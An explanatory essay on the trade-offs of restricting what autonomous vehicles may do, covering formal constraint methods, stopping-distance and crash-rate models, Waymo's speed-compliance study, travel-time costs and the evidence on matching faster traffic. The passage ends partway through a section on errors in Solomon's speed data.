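# Restricting what autonomous vehicles may do: speed limits, formal rules and the cost in capability

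## Possible actions, permitted actions and capability

An autonomous vehicle is a car, truck or shuttle that can drive in traffic without a person working the controls. Like any other vehicle, it can physically do many things nobody wants it to do, such as driving at 80 mph where the limit is 65, crossing a solid line, following a few feet behind another car, or passing a school bus that has stopped to let children off. Laws forbid some of these actions and manufacturers forbid others. Engineers then have to turn each prohibition into software that works while the vehicle is moving. Every prohibition makes some trips longer or leaves the vehicle stuck in some situations, so it should reduce risk in return.

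### From sensor data to a trajectory

The older way to build such a vehicle is as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the usual order. Cameras, radar, satellite positioning and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) supply the raw data. Localisation software works out where the car is on a stored map. Perception software identifies other vehicles, pedestrians and the drivable surface, and prediction software forecasts where other road users will go over the next several seconds. A planner then produces a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at each point, and a controller turns it into steering, throttle and brake commands. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the trajectory as a list of timed waypoints. It has to be dynamically feasible, so it can't include a bend tighter than the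 tyres can hold.

The newer approach is to train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. Engineers first train the network to imitate human drivers, then refine it with reinforcement learning, which rewards outcomes such as smoother driving and wider safety margins. Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with such a network in version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024.

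In *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that many systems called "end-to-end" keep internal maps, object lists and safety filters, and that their outputs range from raw steering commands to complete trajectories. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, describes a mixed design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Learned components fuse the sensor data, predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories, and a separate onboard layer then verifies those trajectories.

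To someone restricting the car, the form of the output matters more than its label. A trajectory covers the next few seconds, so software can compare it with a speed limit or a lane marking before the car moves. If the output is only a steering angle, the software would first have to work out where it would take the car.

### Automated driving and driver assistance

SAE International, an engineering association, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software together perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, which helps with steering, speed or both while a human remains responsible and must supervise. Automatic emergency braking falls outside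 the scale because it intervenes only for a moment.

How much of the driving a car does is a poor guide to whether its system counts as driver assistance or automated driving. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can drive a whole city trip to a chosen destination, but it counts as driver assistance because the person in the driver's seat has to watch the road and is responsible for what happens.

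*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from UNECE, the United Nations body that sets vehicle standards, governs driver assistance. The maker must design the system to follow national traffic rules in manoeuvres the system starts, but when the driver starts a manoeuvre, the system only assists, with no assurance that the result is legal. The regulation states that full compliance may be impossible because traffic rules vary so much between countries, and it relies on the driver to comply where the system does not. An automated driving system has no driver to do this. Under the first global rules for these systems, which UN News (2026) reported in June, manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

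### The subset argument

The state *s* describes the car and its surroundings at one moment, including the car's position and speed, the layout of the road and what everyone nearby is doing. The feasible actions, A(s), are everything the vehicle could physically do from that state. The permitted actions, P(s), are the feasible actions that the rules in force allow. Both sets change constantly. Accelerating from 65 to 80 mph is feasible on a dry, open highway but may not be feasible uphill with a trailer, and whether it is permitted depends on the posted speed limit.

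Now give each action *a* a score Q(s, a), higher for better results once time, comfort and danger have all counted. Then:

(highest Q(s, a) over P(s)) ≤ (highest Q(s, a) over A(s))

The best permitted action is also feasible, so the best feasible action must score at least as well. The difference between their scores is how much the restriction lowers the best achievable score in that state, and it is zero whenever the best feasible action is permitted. The same argument applies to whole trips, since the driving strategies that obey a rule throughout are a subset of all driving strategies.

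The inequality assumes that the scores stay fixed. If pedestrians learn that robotaxis always stop and start stepping out in front of them, the restriction has changed how other people behave. The scores then change too, and we can no longer use the inequality to determine whether the rule was a loss.

### Why a restriction can help a fallible driver

A bigger gap in the argument is that it compares best choices, which real drivers don't reliably make. Neither a person nor a planner knows Q, so each estimates it and takes the action that looks best. An action can look best because the driver has overrated it.

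Suppose a car is crawling behind a tractor, with a solid line to one side. Waiting is worth 2. Overtaking is worth −100 because a motorcycle is coming round the bend, but the software has missed the motorcycle and values overtaking at 5. Without a rule, the car overtakes and gets −100. With a rule that removes every line-crossing action, it waits and gets 2. Waiting was the best action, so the rule removes nothing of value and improves the outcome by 102.

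The rule does harm when the road is clear and the software has read it correctly. A restriction helps a fallible driver if, on the occasions when it changes the driver's choice, the replacement action is better on average than the original one. This condition can easily fail. A driver with excellent judgement of gaps probably loses more than it gains from a ban on overtaking, and a rule that is too broad prevents evasive manoeuvres as well as mistakes.

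Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that compares every proposed trajectory with physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if one breaks a limit or risks a collision. This is good evidence that an experienced operator thinks its learned driver needs a check, but weak evidence of how much the check improves safety, because Waymo doesn't report how often the system intervenes. The system also uses AI and can presumably make mistakes of its own.

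Networks that learn from human driving reproduce human biases along with human skill, as Nebot and Berrio Perez note. If most drivers in the training data do 80 in a 65 mph zone, a good imitator will also do 80, without any judgement that 80 is safe.

### Four meanings of capability

When people say that rules make autonomous cars less capable, they could mean several things by capability. One is top speed and agility, which depend on the motor, tyres and brakes and determine what is in A(s). A 65 mph cap in software doesn't change these. Another is trip time, which the cap increases only where the road and traffic would have allowed more than 65 mph.

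A third meaning of capability is the range of situations the car can handle. A speed cap hardly affects this range, but a rule about lane markings might narrow it. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the only way past is over a solid line, a car that may never cross the line will wait until someone moves the van. Cooper and Levy (2022), in *Fast or Accurate?*, observe that autonomous vehicles will sometimes need to break state traffic law for safety, by crossing double lines or even driving backwards on a highway. They add that the US road safety regulator accepts the need for this flexibility.

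Driving skill, in the terms above, is how close the car's choices come to the best ones available. A cap doesn't make a car worse at noticing cyclists. Results can improve without any change in skill, as they did behind the tractor, so a good safety record under tight rules only partly measures how well the software drives.

Cooper and Levy mainly discuss a different trade-off, between how accurately a car perceives its surroundings and how quickly it makes decisions. A car's sensors may disagree at any instant, for example when one camera has a pedestrian in view and another does not yet. Reconciling them makes the car's picture of its surroundings more accurate but takes time. The car probably has time to do this on an empty country road, but on a busy street an extra half-second spent confirming that a jaywalker is there could be catastrophic. Cooper and Levy therefore describe the balance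 between accuracy and speed as a "movable dial dependent on context". They argue that regulators should have a say in it, because a choice made deep in the software affects the risk to the public.

Much of this also applies to restrictions. There are many settings between letting a car do anything and letting it do almost nothing, and because P(s) depends on the state, the setting outside a school can differ from the setting on an empty interstate. The analogy is limited, though, because deciding faster always leaves less time to decide accurately, whereas a restriction can leave capability unchanged in most of the states a car passes through and reduce it greatly in a few.

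### Constraints, penalties, domains and limiters

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) covers the two basic ways to put a rule into a planner. One is a hard constraint, a condition that every trajectory must meet, such as speed ≤ limit, or distance to the next car ≥ some minimum. The planner rejects any trajectory that fails, however good it is otherwise. Hard constraints can also rule out whole manoeuvres. In one planner the paper describes, detecting a no-passing zone disables lane changes for overtaking (action masking is the equivalent for a learned driving policy).

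A soft constraint leaves the action available and charges for it. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, treats a rule as a function that assigns each outcome a degree of violation, with zero for full compliance. For speeding, the degree might simply be the number of miles per hour over the limit. The planner then picks the action with the highest value of

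Q(s, a) − λ × violation(a)

where the weight λ says how much a unit of violation costs. With λ at 1, the car will do 80 in a 65 zone whenever the benefit exceeds 15. Strictly speaking, nothing has left the set of available actions; some have become expensive. With a large enough λ the car behaves as if the constraint were hard, until it meets a state in which every feasible action breaks a rule. P(s) is then empty and a hard constraint leaves the planner with no answer, whereas penalties still rank the bad options, as do rulebooks, which put rules in order of priority.

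An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system's maker has designed it to drive. It limits the states the car may enter, whereas a rule limits what the car may do once it is there. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the draft UN rules, lists what manufacturers must describe: geography, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic. The domain in Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed in California, includes all road types and "all speed limits", which means the car may use roads with any limit but may not exceed it. The domain excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road. According to the statement, the cars also tend to slow down as fog thickens, but this is the software's choice of speed rather than a restriction.

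Regulators can also shrink a domain, for the same reason that applied behind the tractor. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways in November 2026. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. By the company's own count, over more than 270 million miles, its cars have had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. A driver may be very good on average and still go wrong repeatedly in one kind of place. But the order is a blunt remedy, because it stops all of Waymo's driverless freeway trips in the state to keep the cars out of a few closures. Waymo then paused such trips in its other markets too.

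A physical limiter removes actions from A(s) itself. If an engine governor cuts power at 65 mph, neither the software nor a passenger can get more power above that speed, even in an emergency. A cap in the driving software can include exceptions.

### Who sets the limit, and who bears the risk

Limits come from the law, the maker and the person in the car. UNECE's regulation on driver assistance distinguishes the speed range the maker designed the system for, the maximum the driver has set, and the current maximum up to which the system will control the car. In the simplest arrangement, the lowest limit applies. On a road with a 65 mph limit, in a car whose system works up to 85, a passenger who asks for 60 gets 60 and a passenger who asks for 75 gets 65. Some makers add a speed offset, a set margin above the detected limit, so the software's P(s) includes speeds that the law prohibits.

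Wongpiromsarn gives the difficult case of a highway with a 65 mph limit on which most people drive at 80. An autonomous vehicle may raise the risk of a crash whether it keeps to the limit or matches the speed of traffic.

Both speeds endanger the car's passengers, but they endanger different people outside it. At 65 mph, other vehicles come up from behind 15 mph faster and have to brake or change lanes. This endangers the drivers around the car, most of whom are breaking the limit themselves, and the car's passengers arrive later. At 80, the car needs more room to stop and hits harder. This endangers road workers, people in stalled cars and the one driver who is keeping to 65, none of whom gains anything from the quicker trip. The legal exposure stays with the driver if the car has driver assistance, but most likely falls on the company if it has an automated driving system, because then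 nobody on board is driving.

So the effect of the cap depends on whose interests Q counts. If Q counts only the passengers, 80 may well score higher, and a cap at 65 looks like a loss. If Q also counts the road worker, the best feasible action may already be 65, in which case the cap doesn't lower the best available score and only stops the car from saving its passengers time by putting someone else at risk.

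## What a speed cap saves and what it costs

### Stopping distance

When something appears in the road, a car first travels at full speed while the driver or the software reacts, and then slows under braking. With a reaction time *t* and steady braking at a rate *b*, a car moving at speed *v* stops in a distance of

v × t + v² / (2b)

Suppose the reaction takes one second and the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², a hard stop on a dry road. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s) the car covers 13.4 m before it starts to slow and another 13.4² / 14 = 12.8 m while braking, about 26 m altogether.

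At 35 mph (15.65 m/s), the car travels 15.65 m before it starts braking, which leaves about 10.6 m of the slower car's stopping distance. At the end of that distance it is still moving at √(15.65² − 2 × 7 × 10.6) = 9.8 m/s, or about 22 mph. If a pedestrian is standing there, the faster car hits them at that speed, while the slower car stops just short.

An extra 5 mph at the start becomes 22 mph at the end because braking removes the same amount of energy per metre, and energy grows with the square of speed. A car therefore loses most of its speed in the last few metres, and the faster car hits the pedestrian before reaching that stretch. By the same calculation, a car on a highway needs 89 m to stop from 65 mph, and a car that started at 80 mph is still doing 51 mph at that point.

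Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) has a similar example with a quicker reaction (0.7 seconds) and gentler braking (about 5.9 m/s²). The 30 mph car again stops in about 26 m, and the 35 mph car is still going 20.8 mph at that point. A third car, which starts at 59 mph, the highest speed Waymo's vehicles had recorded on a 30 mph road, is still going 56.6 mph there.

Software may well react faster than a person, but a lower speed cap would still shorten its stopping distance. With a half-second reaction, a car stops in about 25 m from 35 mph and in under 20 m from 30 mph. At the point where the slower car has stopped, the faster one is still doing 20 mph. The argument for letting software drive faster is that it can stop from 35 mph in slightly less distance than a slower-reacting driver needs from 30 mph. However, better reactions shorten the stopping distance from both speeds and narrow the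 gap between them only a little.

How badly the pedestrian is hurt also depends heavily on speed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *With the right mindset speed limiting technology can be liberating* puts the chance of severe injury at 25% when the car is going 25 mph and 50% at 33 mph. *Potential Safety Benefits Associated with Speed Limit Compliance* (Campolettano, Kusano and Victor, 2025) uses a curve that gives 22% at 30 mph and 45% at 40 mph. The second set of estimates is lower, but in both the risk roughly doubles when speed rises by 8 to 10 mph.

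### Crash rates and average speed

The stopping formula covers an emergency that has already begun. To find out how many fewer people get hurt when the traffic on a road slows down, researchers use crash records. Elvik (2019), in *A comprehensive and unified framework for analysing the effects on injuries*, uses an exponential model:

relative crash rate = exp(β × change in mean speed in km/h)

The coefficient β is 0.08 for fatal injuries, 0.06 for serious ones and 0.04 for slight ones. If the average speed on a road falls by 5 km/h (about 3 mph), deaths fall by a third, since exp(−0.08 × 5) = 0.67. Serious injuries fall by 26% and slight ones by 18%.

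The 0.08 comes from *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety* (Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 18 estimates for deaths. In each case, an authority had changed a speed limit or its enforcement, and the mean speed of traffic was known before and after. The model fits the data very well, but when the researchers chained the estimates together, the result implied that slowing traffic from 125 to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which they call implausible. They consider the results for starting speeds of 95 km/h (59 mph) or less more robust, so the model is more reliable for a city street than for a highway with a 65 mph limit.

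The formula also models traffic as a whole. Slowing one car by 5 km/h barely changes the average speed on a busy road, and the formula does not imply that the risk of dying falls by 33% for that car's passengers.

Elvik and colleagues reanalysed three Australian studies of individual cars, which compared cars that had crashed with other cars, and found a curve of the same shape, perhaps slightly flatter. They accept the objection that these studies didn't control for who was driving. People who speed may also drink more or look at the road less, and those habits would then cause some of the extra crashes. A robotaxi doing 5 km/h over the limit would need more distance to stop but wouldn't have those habits, so the curve for human drivers may overstate the safety benefit of capping its speed.

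### Waymo's estimate for two cities

A speed cap affects only the drivers above it, so average speed is a crude measure of its effect. Elvik therefore divides the spread of speeds on a road into twelve intervals, each half a standard deviation wide. Each interval has a relative rate, exp(β × (interval speed − mean speed)), which the model multiplies by the share of drivers in that interval. The effect of a change on crashes is the sum of the twelve products after the change divided by the sum before it.

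On Norwegian roads with an 80 km/h limit, for example, the mean speed was 76.1 km/h. The fastest 0.6% of drivers averaged 95.9 km/h and had almost five times the fatality rate of a driver at the mean speed. The model attributes 72% of deaths to the faster half of drivers. In another of Elvik's examples, a measure that mainly slows the fastest drivers cuts mean speed by only 2.3 km/h. The simple formula predicts that this would reduce deaths by 17%, and the interval version predicts 29%.

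Campolettano and colleagues applied the interval version to Phoenix and San Francisco. They measured how fast people drive there using Waymo's robotaxis, whose sensors track the speed of everything nearby. Because a robotaxi keeping to the limit slows down the cars behind it, they measured only oncoming vehicles within 30 metres, on straight stretches where traffic was flowing freely. On two dry weekdays in September 2024, they collected over a million observations, each one a vehicle's average speed over a stretch of road.

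Depending on the city and the road's limit, 33–49% of drivers were speeding. Between 10% and 23% exceeded the limit by more than 5 mph, and 2–8% by more than 10 mph.

For the "after" case, the researchers used the speeds of Waymo's cars on the same streets. On San Francisco's 30 mph roads, replacing human drivers' speeds with Waymo's cut predicted deaths by 34%, serious injuries by 23% and slight injuries by 14%. Across all road types, the predicted fall in deaths ranged from 27% to 43%. Applying these reductions to the deaths recorded in 2021 and 2022 gives about 82 lives saved a year, 75 in the Phoenix area and 7 in San Francisco, or 30% of the deaths on those roads.

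The 82 lives are a projection, since no traffic was actually slowed. The paper acknowledges that two days of driving is a convenience sample, that season and weather could change the result, and that the model doesn't account for the circumstances of particular crashes. The paper also excludes roads with limits of 40 mph or of 50 mph and above, which had about half of the two areas' fatal collisions, so the total for all roads could be higher.

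The study replaces human drivers' speeds with those of Waymo's cars, which speed less but also drive slowly less often, so it doesn't model a speed cap alone. This probably makes little difference, because slow cars account for few deaths.

The size of the effect is harder to judge. In the model, a speed cap prevents about 30% of deaths in Phoenix, but official records list speeding as a factor in only 28% of fatal collisions, and some of those people would have died even at the limit. Either the records miss a lot of minor speeding, which is plausible because few investigators can tell 34 mph from 30 after a crash, or the model somewhat overestimates the effect.

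All three authors work for Waymo, which sells rides in cars that keep to the speed limit and would like regulators to value that, but the paper declares no interests. According to Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero*, the paper passed peer review and appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The coefficients and death counts come from outside the company, which gave Waymo less room to influence the result than if it had supplied all the inputs.

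Injuries have also fallen where cities lowered their speed limits, though by widely varying amounts. Campolettano and colleagues cite studies of New York, where injuries fell by 39% on streets whose limit dropped from 30 to 25 mph, compared with streets where it didn't. After similar cuts in Seattle, the odds of a crash causing injury fell by 17% downtown, but the 7% fall elsewhere could have been chance. The same paper describes a Swedish estimate that is closer to a pure cap. Vadeby (2023) estimates that national road deaths would fall by 20% if every speeding driver slowed to the limit and everyone else drove as before.

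### Minutes lost

The most a cap can cost a traveller is easy to work out. Over a distance D,

time lost = D × (1/capped speed − 1/uncapped speed)

Waymo's rides in California averaged 4.25 miles in the third quarter of 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That distance takes 7 minutes 17 seconds at a constant 35 mph, and a 30 mph cap adds 73 seconds. On a 200-mile highway trip, driving at 65 mph instead of 80 adds 35 minutes to a drive of two and a half hours.

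Slowing down by 5 mph adds less time per mile at higher speeds. Dropping from 35 to 30 mph adds 17 seconds a mile, but dropping from 80 to 75 adds only 3. In Elvik's model, each extra mile per hour raises the rate of deaths by the same percentage at any starting speed. Cutting the top few miles per hour therefore loses the least time for a given percentage reduction in deaths, and highway trips lose a lot of time mainly because they are long.

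Drivers can rarely hold 35 mph for four miles in city traffic, and one who speeds between two red lights usually just waits longer at the second. Liu and Tate (2004), in *Network effects of intelligent speed adaptation systems*, simulated a mandatory cap in part of Leeds, in northern England, with 120 junctions and up to 18,000 trips in the peak hour. Intelligent speed adaptation is equipment that finds the local limit and either warns the driver or keeps the car from exceeding it. The cap removed bursts of high speed, cut fuel use by 8% when every car had it, and left average journey times unchanged.

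A simulation of Ghent in Belgium gave a less favourable result. Capping half of the cars lowered average speed from 30 to 28.7 km/h and increased total travel time, according to the review of earlier work in *An exploratory study to determine if a critical mass exists*, by Searson, Woolley and Crotty. Half of the travel time in that network was queuing. Together, the two simulations suggest that a cap in a congested city adds between nothing and a few per cent to travel time, well below the 17% that the formula gives for driving at 30 rather than 35 mph.

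### Why robotaxi trips take longer

Robotaxi passengers have sometimes lost far more time than this. Forbes compared fifty sample rides in Los Angeles in late 2024, according to Futurism. The average trip took 33 minutes 58 seconds in a Waymo and 15 minutes 20 seconds with an Uber or Lyft driver. Waymo passengers also waited about twice as long for pickup, 7.2 minutes compared with 3.4.

Speed limits can explain only a small part of the difference. Even if the human drivers had done 80 mph in a 65 mph zone for the whole trip, driving the same route at the limit would have added about three and a half minutes to their 15-minute trip. That leaves another 15 minutes of the difference to explain. Waymo's cars did not take passengers on freeways at the time, and in Los Angeles a route without freeways can be very slow.

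Waymo's move onto freeways in late 2025 supports this explanation. It cut some ride times in the San Francisco Bay Area by as much as 50%, according to *Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Freeways*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. Halving the Los Angeles average would bring it to 17 minutes, close to the human drivers' time. The cars kept to the speed limit on freeways too, except in rare situations, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The 50% figure describes the best cases, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that the choice of road affected ride times several times more than the speed cap did.

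Cautious driving also increases travel time. *Exploring the impact of automated vehicles lane-changing behavior on urban network efficiency* (2023) reports simulations in which average travel time rose as automated vehicles replaced ordinary ones, by up to 7.35% when all the vehicles were automated. The study concerned lane changing, which a company could improve with better software without changing the speed cap.

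The ban on driverless freeway trips that followed the construction-zone incidents has brought the routing problem back. It is the second such interruption of 2026. Sataua reports that Waymo also stopped freeway rides nationwide in May and restored them gradually from late July. Hubbard calculates that Waymo gave about 288,000 rides a week in California in July and August and about 357,000 in September, when freeway access was returning. The fleet size and other things also changed over the summer, so freeway access may account for only some of the increase. Still, a passenger who finds robotaxis slow in December 2026 is probably noticing the lack of freeway routes much more than the speed limit.

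### Putting a price on minutes and deaths

Part of the risk from speeding falls on people outside the car, who save no time by it. Economists call this an external cost. In Phoenix and San Francisco, most people killed on the roads are pedestrians, cyclists and others outside cars, according to Campolettano and colleagues.

Economists compare the time with the risk by converting both into money. They infer the value of travel time from what people pay to save it, for instance on toll roads, and often from wages when the trip is for work. For deaths they use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people would pay to reduce small risks of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. That $10 million is not the price of a particular person's life or a sum anyone would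 accept for certain death.

If travel time is valued at an illustrative $20 an hour and a life at $10 million, preventing one death is worth 500,000 hours of travel. Campolettano and colleagues estimate that compliance in Phoenix would save one life for every 196 million miles driven. Spread over those miles, 500,000 hours is about 9 seconds a mile. If each car carries one person and the cap delays the average car by less than that, the lives saved are worth more than the time lost, even without counting other benefits.

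The average delay on city streets probably falls below the threshold. If half of all cars were doing 35 on a 30 mph road, which is about as bad as the worst roads in the study, and never met a red light or a queue, the average delay would be just under 9 seconds per mile. Red lights and queues are common on real streets, so the actual delay would be smaller, and the calculation leaves out the nonfatal injuries a cap would prevent. But the threshold would halve if each car carried two people, or if the model overstated the lives saved by a factor of two. The result for city streets holds up fairly well under either change, though perhaps not under both together.

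The trade-off is much closer for the highway trip. Saving thirty-five minutes at $20 an hour is worth about $11.50, so in money terms driving at 80 is worthwhile unless it adds more than about 1.2 deaths per million such trips. There is no good estimate of that increase. At the death rate of Phoenix's city streets, 200 miles of driving kills someone on about 3.4 trips in a million, so an increase of about a third would cancel the gain. Freeways have fewer deaths per mile, so the percentage increase would have to be larger there.

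Elvik's formula predicts a sevenfold rise from 65 to 80 mph, but Elvik and colleagues are wary of the data at those speeds. A study of US states by Farmer (2019), cited by Campolettano and colleagues, found that a 5 mph increase in the maximum limit was associated with 8% more deaths per mile on interstates and freeways. Three such increases would add about 26%, which is too little to justify a 65 mph cap. That figure probably understates the effect of driving 15 mph faster, because drivers don't speed up by the full 5 mph when a limit rises. The cap is therefore clearly justified if one trusts Elvik's formula, but not if one relies on Farmer's estimate.

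These sums depend partly on ethical choices. One is whether to add up 73-second losses over millions of trips, which gives an enormous number of hours even though few people could do anything with an extra 73 seconds. One could also argue that time gained by breaking the law shouldn't count as a benefit, in which case the cap takes away nothing a speeding driver was entitled to. A total in dollars also treats a passenger's convenience and a cyclist's safety as interchangeable, even though the cyclist never agreed to the exchange.

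### One capped car and a capped fleet

A head-on collision is the simplest case in which one car obeying the speed limit brings only part of the benefit. On a road with a 30 mph limit, Campolettano and colleagues estimate that the risk of serious injury is 32% when both cars are doing 40 mph. The risk falls to 18% if one car keeps to the limit and to 9% if both do.

Speed-limited cars also slow down other cars. In a 2011 study that the University of Adelaide published in 2024, Searson and colleagues simulated a 12 km road and raised the share of speed-limited cars in steps of 5%. Drivers without a limiter slowed down because they got stuck behind cars that had one. Average speed fell fastest as the share rose from zero to 40%. In the basic scenario, which had one lane, traffic with 30–40% limited cars looked almost the same as traffic in which every car was limited.

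The effect was stronger in heavy traffic and weaker where people could overtake. The model's ordinary drivers also varied less than real ones and included fewer very fast drivers, which may make traffic look easier to slow than it is. In a Swedish simulation that Campolettano and colleagues describe, a larger share of vehicles had to comply. The speed that 85% of drivers stay below fell measurably when only 10% of vehicles complied, but it came close to the limit only when more than 70% did.

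A speed-capped robotaxi on a single-lane road also slows the drivers behind it, which lowers their risk as well as its own but means that they, like its passengers, arrive later. According to SWOV, the Dutch road safety institute, speed limiters are more effective where speeding is more frequent and more serious.

Some effects of a speed cap are very small until most cars comply. A lone car at the limit is slower than the traffic around it, which some people consider dangerous in itself, but in a fully capped fleet that difference largely disappears. Pedestrians could begin to rely on no car doing 45 on a 30 mph street. Following distances and road capacity might change too. A citywide estimate, such as the 82 lives, therefore can't be divided by the number of cars to find what one robotaxi saves. Where other drivers have plenty of room to overtake, the first few capped robotaxis may change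 very little beyond their own stopping distances.

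## The argument for keeping up with faster traffic

On a 65 mph highway where most cars do 80, some people think an automated car would be safer doing 80 as well. Their argument has four steps:

1. Most drivers on the road exceed the limit.
2. A car that is slower than the traffic makes other drivers brake, change lanes and overtake, and some of these manoeuvres end in crashes.
3. Those crashes do more harm than the car's extra speed would.
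4. So the car should have permission to exceed the limit when the traffic does.

### What the companies have done

Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, accepted this argument in August 2014. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's lead software engineer, said keeping to the speed limit could be dangerous when other cars were going much faster. Google therefore let its cars go up to 10 mph over the limit when traffic conditions warranted it, according to ITS International, a trade magazine. Britain's transport department responded that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars, as Road Safety GB's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit* (2014) reports.

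A year later, police in Mountain View, California, stopped one of Google's prototypes for driving too slowly. It was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone because Google had capped the prototypes at 25, according to KTVU's *Google driverless car evades speeding ticket in Mountain View* (2015). This complaint differs from the argument above because the car could have sped up by 11 mph without breaking the legal limit.

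Waymo no longer matches speeding traffic. By 2023 it said its software was designed to follow speed limits. Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?* reports that the company allows small exceptions, such as going slightly over the limit to change lanes. When Waymo opened its freeway service in late 2025, it said the cars could exceed the limit there only "for safety purposes in extraordinary circumstances", according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*.

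Videos from the limited launch of Tesla's robotaxis in Austin in 2025 show the cars going five or more mph over the limit. Tesla enthusiasts who took part defended this as matching the speed of traffic, but Tesla did not answer when Sherwood News asked about its policy. Saleem reports in *NHTSA Has Reportedly Approached Tesla As Its Robotaxis Violated Lane Discipline* that the US road safety regulator contacted Tesla after videos of the launch appeared. Tesla also lets owners of its supervised system choose a speed offset. The robotaxis may be speeding because Tesla chose to allow it, or because they learned from people who speed. In the second case, it is possible that nobody has checked whether the argument for matching traffic holds on a given road.

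### Whether most drivers are speeding

The argument assumes that traffic is moving faster than the limit, which is often untrue on city streets. The Waymo researchers measured speeds in Phoenix and San Francisco and found that fewer than half of drivers were speeding, so a car driving at exactly the limit was at least as fast as the typical driver.

Some people still find such a car annoying. Streetsblog California's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) criticises a *New York Times* article for listing it as a drawback that Waymos hold up drivers who like to go slightly over the limit. These drivers' irritation could lead to risky overtaking, but it isn't evidence that the robotaxi is unusually slow.

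The argument is stronger on freeways, where it also matters most. *Waymo's Highway Launch*, a Road to Autonomy newsletter article, describes a car doing 65 mph in 75–80 mph traffic as "a rolling obstacle". The Waymo researchers didn't measure freeway speeds, but most people who drive on American freeways will find those numbers believable.

### Solomon's curve

The usual evidence that slow cars are dangerous is Solomon (1964), in *Accidents on Main Rural Highways Related to Speed, Driver, and Vehicle*. David Solomon, a researcher at the US Bureau of Public Roads, collected accident reports on about 10,000 drivers from 600 miles of rural highway in 11 states. Concealed equipment on the same highways recorded the speeds of 290,000 drivers. For each range of speeds, Solomon calculated

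involvement rate = drivers in accidents / hundreds of millions of miles driven

Drivers doing about 50 mph in the daytime, close to the average of 52, had 911 accident involvements in 715 million miles, or 127 per 100 million miles. At about 35 mph the rate was 550, and at 22 mph or less it was over 43,000. The rate was lowest, at 84, for drivers doing 63–72 mph, and rose to 139 above that. When Solomon compared each driver's speed with the average on that stretch of road, the rate was lowest near the average and rose on either side of it.

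Solomon also found that the two cars' speeds differed by at least 30 mph in a third of two-car rear-end collisions, but in only 1% of pairs of cars in normal traffic. This is more direct evidence that speed differences cause crashes, though 30 mph is twice the difference in the 65/80 example.

A slow car might be at risk because faster cars keep coming up behind it. The Federal Highway Administration's *Synthesis of Safety Research Related to Speed and Speed Management* (1998) describes a 1971 model by Ezra Hauer in which a car has the fewest encounters with other cars when it travels at the median speed. A slower car is overtaken more often, and a faster one overtakes more often. Suppose a lane carries 1,000 cars an hour at 80 mph, or 12.5 cars per mile. A car doing 65 mph in that lane would have about 188 cars an hour (12.5 × 15) coming up behind it, or about three a minute, while a car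 doing 80 would have none.

Most of those encounters end with a driver changing lanes. To find out how many end in crashes, we need reliable accident data, and Solomon's data has serious problems.

### Slow cars that were turning

Many of the slow cars in Solomon's accident reports were probably slowing to turn or had just pulled out of a side road. A driver who brakes to 15 mph for a farm entrance and gets hit from behind counts as a slow driver. Such crashes are weak evidence about the risk of driving steadily below the speed of traffic.

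Solomon had considered this and thought that up to half of the involvements at 10–30 mph might have happened at intersections, but he pointed out that removing half of them would barely change the shape of the curve. Half of a rate of 43,000 is still very high.

Solomon also underestimated how many miles were driven slowly. He measured ordinary speeds away from intersections and other features that make drivers slow down, so his estimate left out most of the short stretches where people were braking to turn. But the accident reports included crashes on those stretches. By his estimate, only 0.1% of daytime miles were driven at 22 mph or less. Dividing the crashes by so few miles makes slow driving look extremely dangerous.

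The Research Triangle Institute tried to fix this in 1970, using sensors in the road and trained investigators on a state highway in Indiana. According to the Federal Highway Administration, turning vehicles were involved in 44% of the crashes. Without those crashes, the risk was nearly the same for all cars within 15 mph of the average speed. Cars much further from the average, in either direction, still had about six times the average risk. The study had only 114 crashes, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but a car going 65 mph among cars going 80 is right at the edge of that 15 mph range.

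### Errors in the recorded speeds

Solomon measured the speeds of ordinary drivers with equipment, but he took the speeds of crashed cars from accident reports, which relied on estimates by police, witnesses or the drivers themselves. He found that the curve would change only slightly if every driver had understated his speed by 5 mph. White and Nelson used numerical examples in *Some effects of measurement errors in estimating involvement rate* to show that random errors are a bigger problem.

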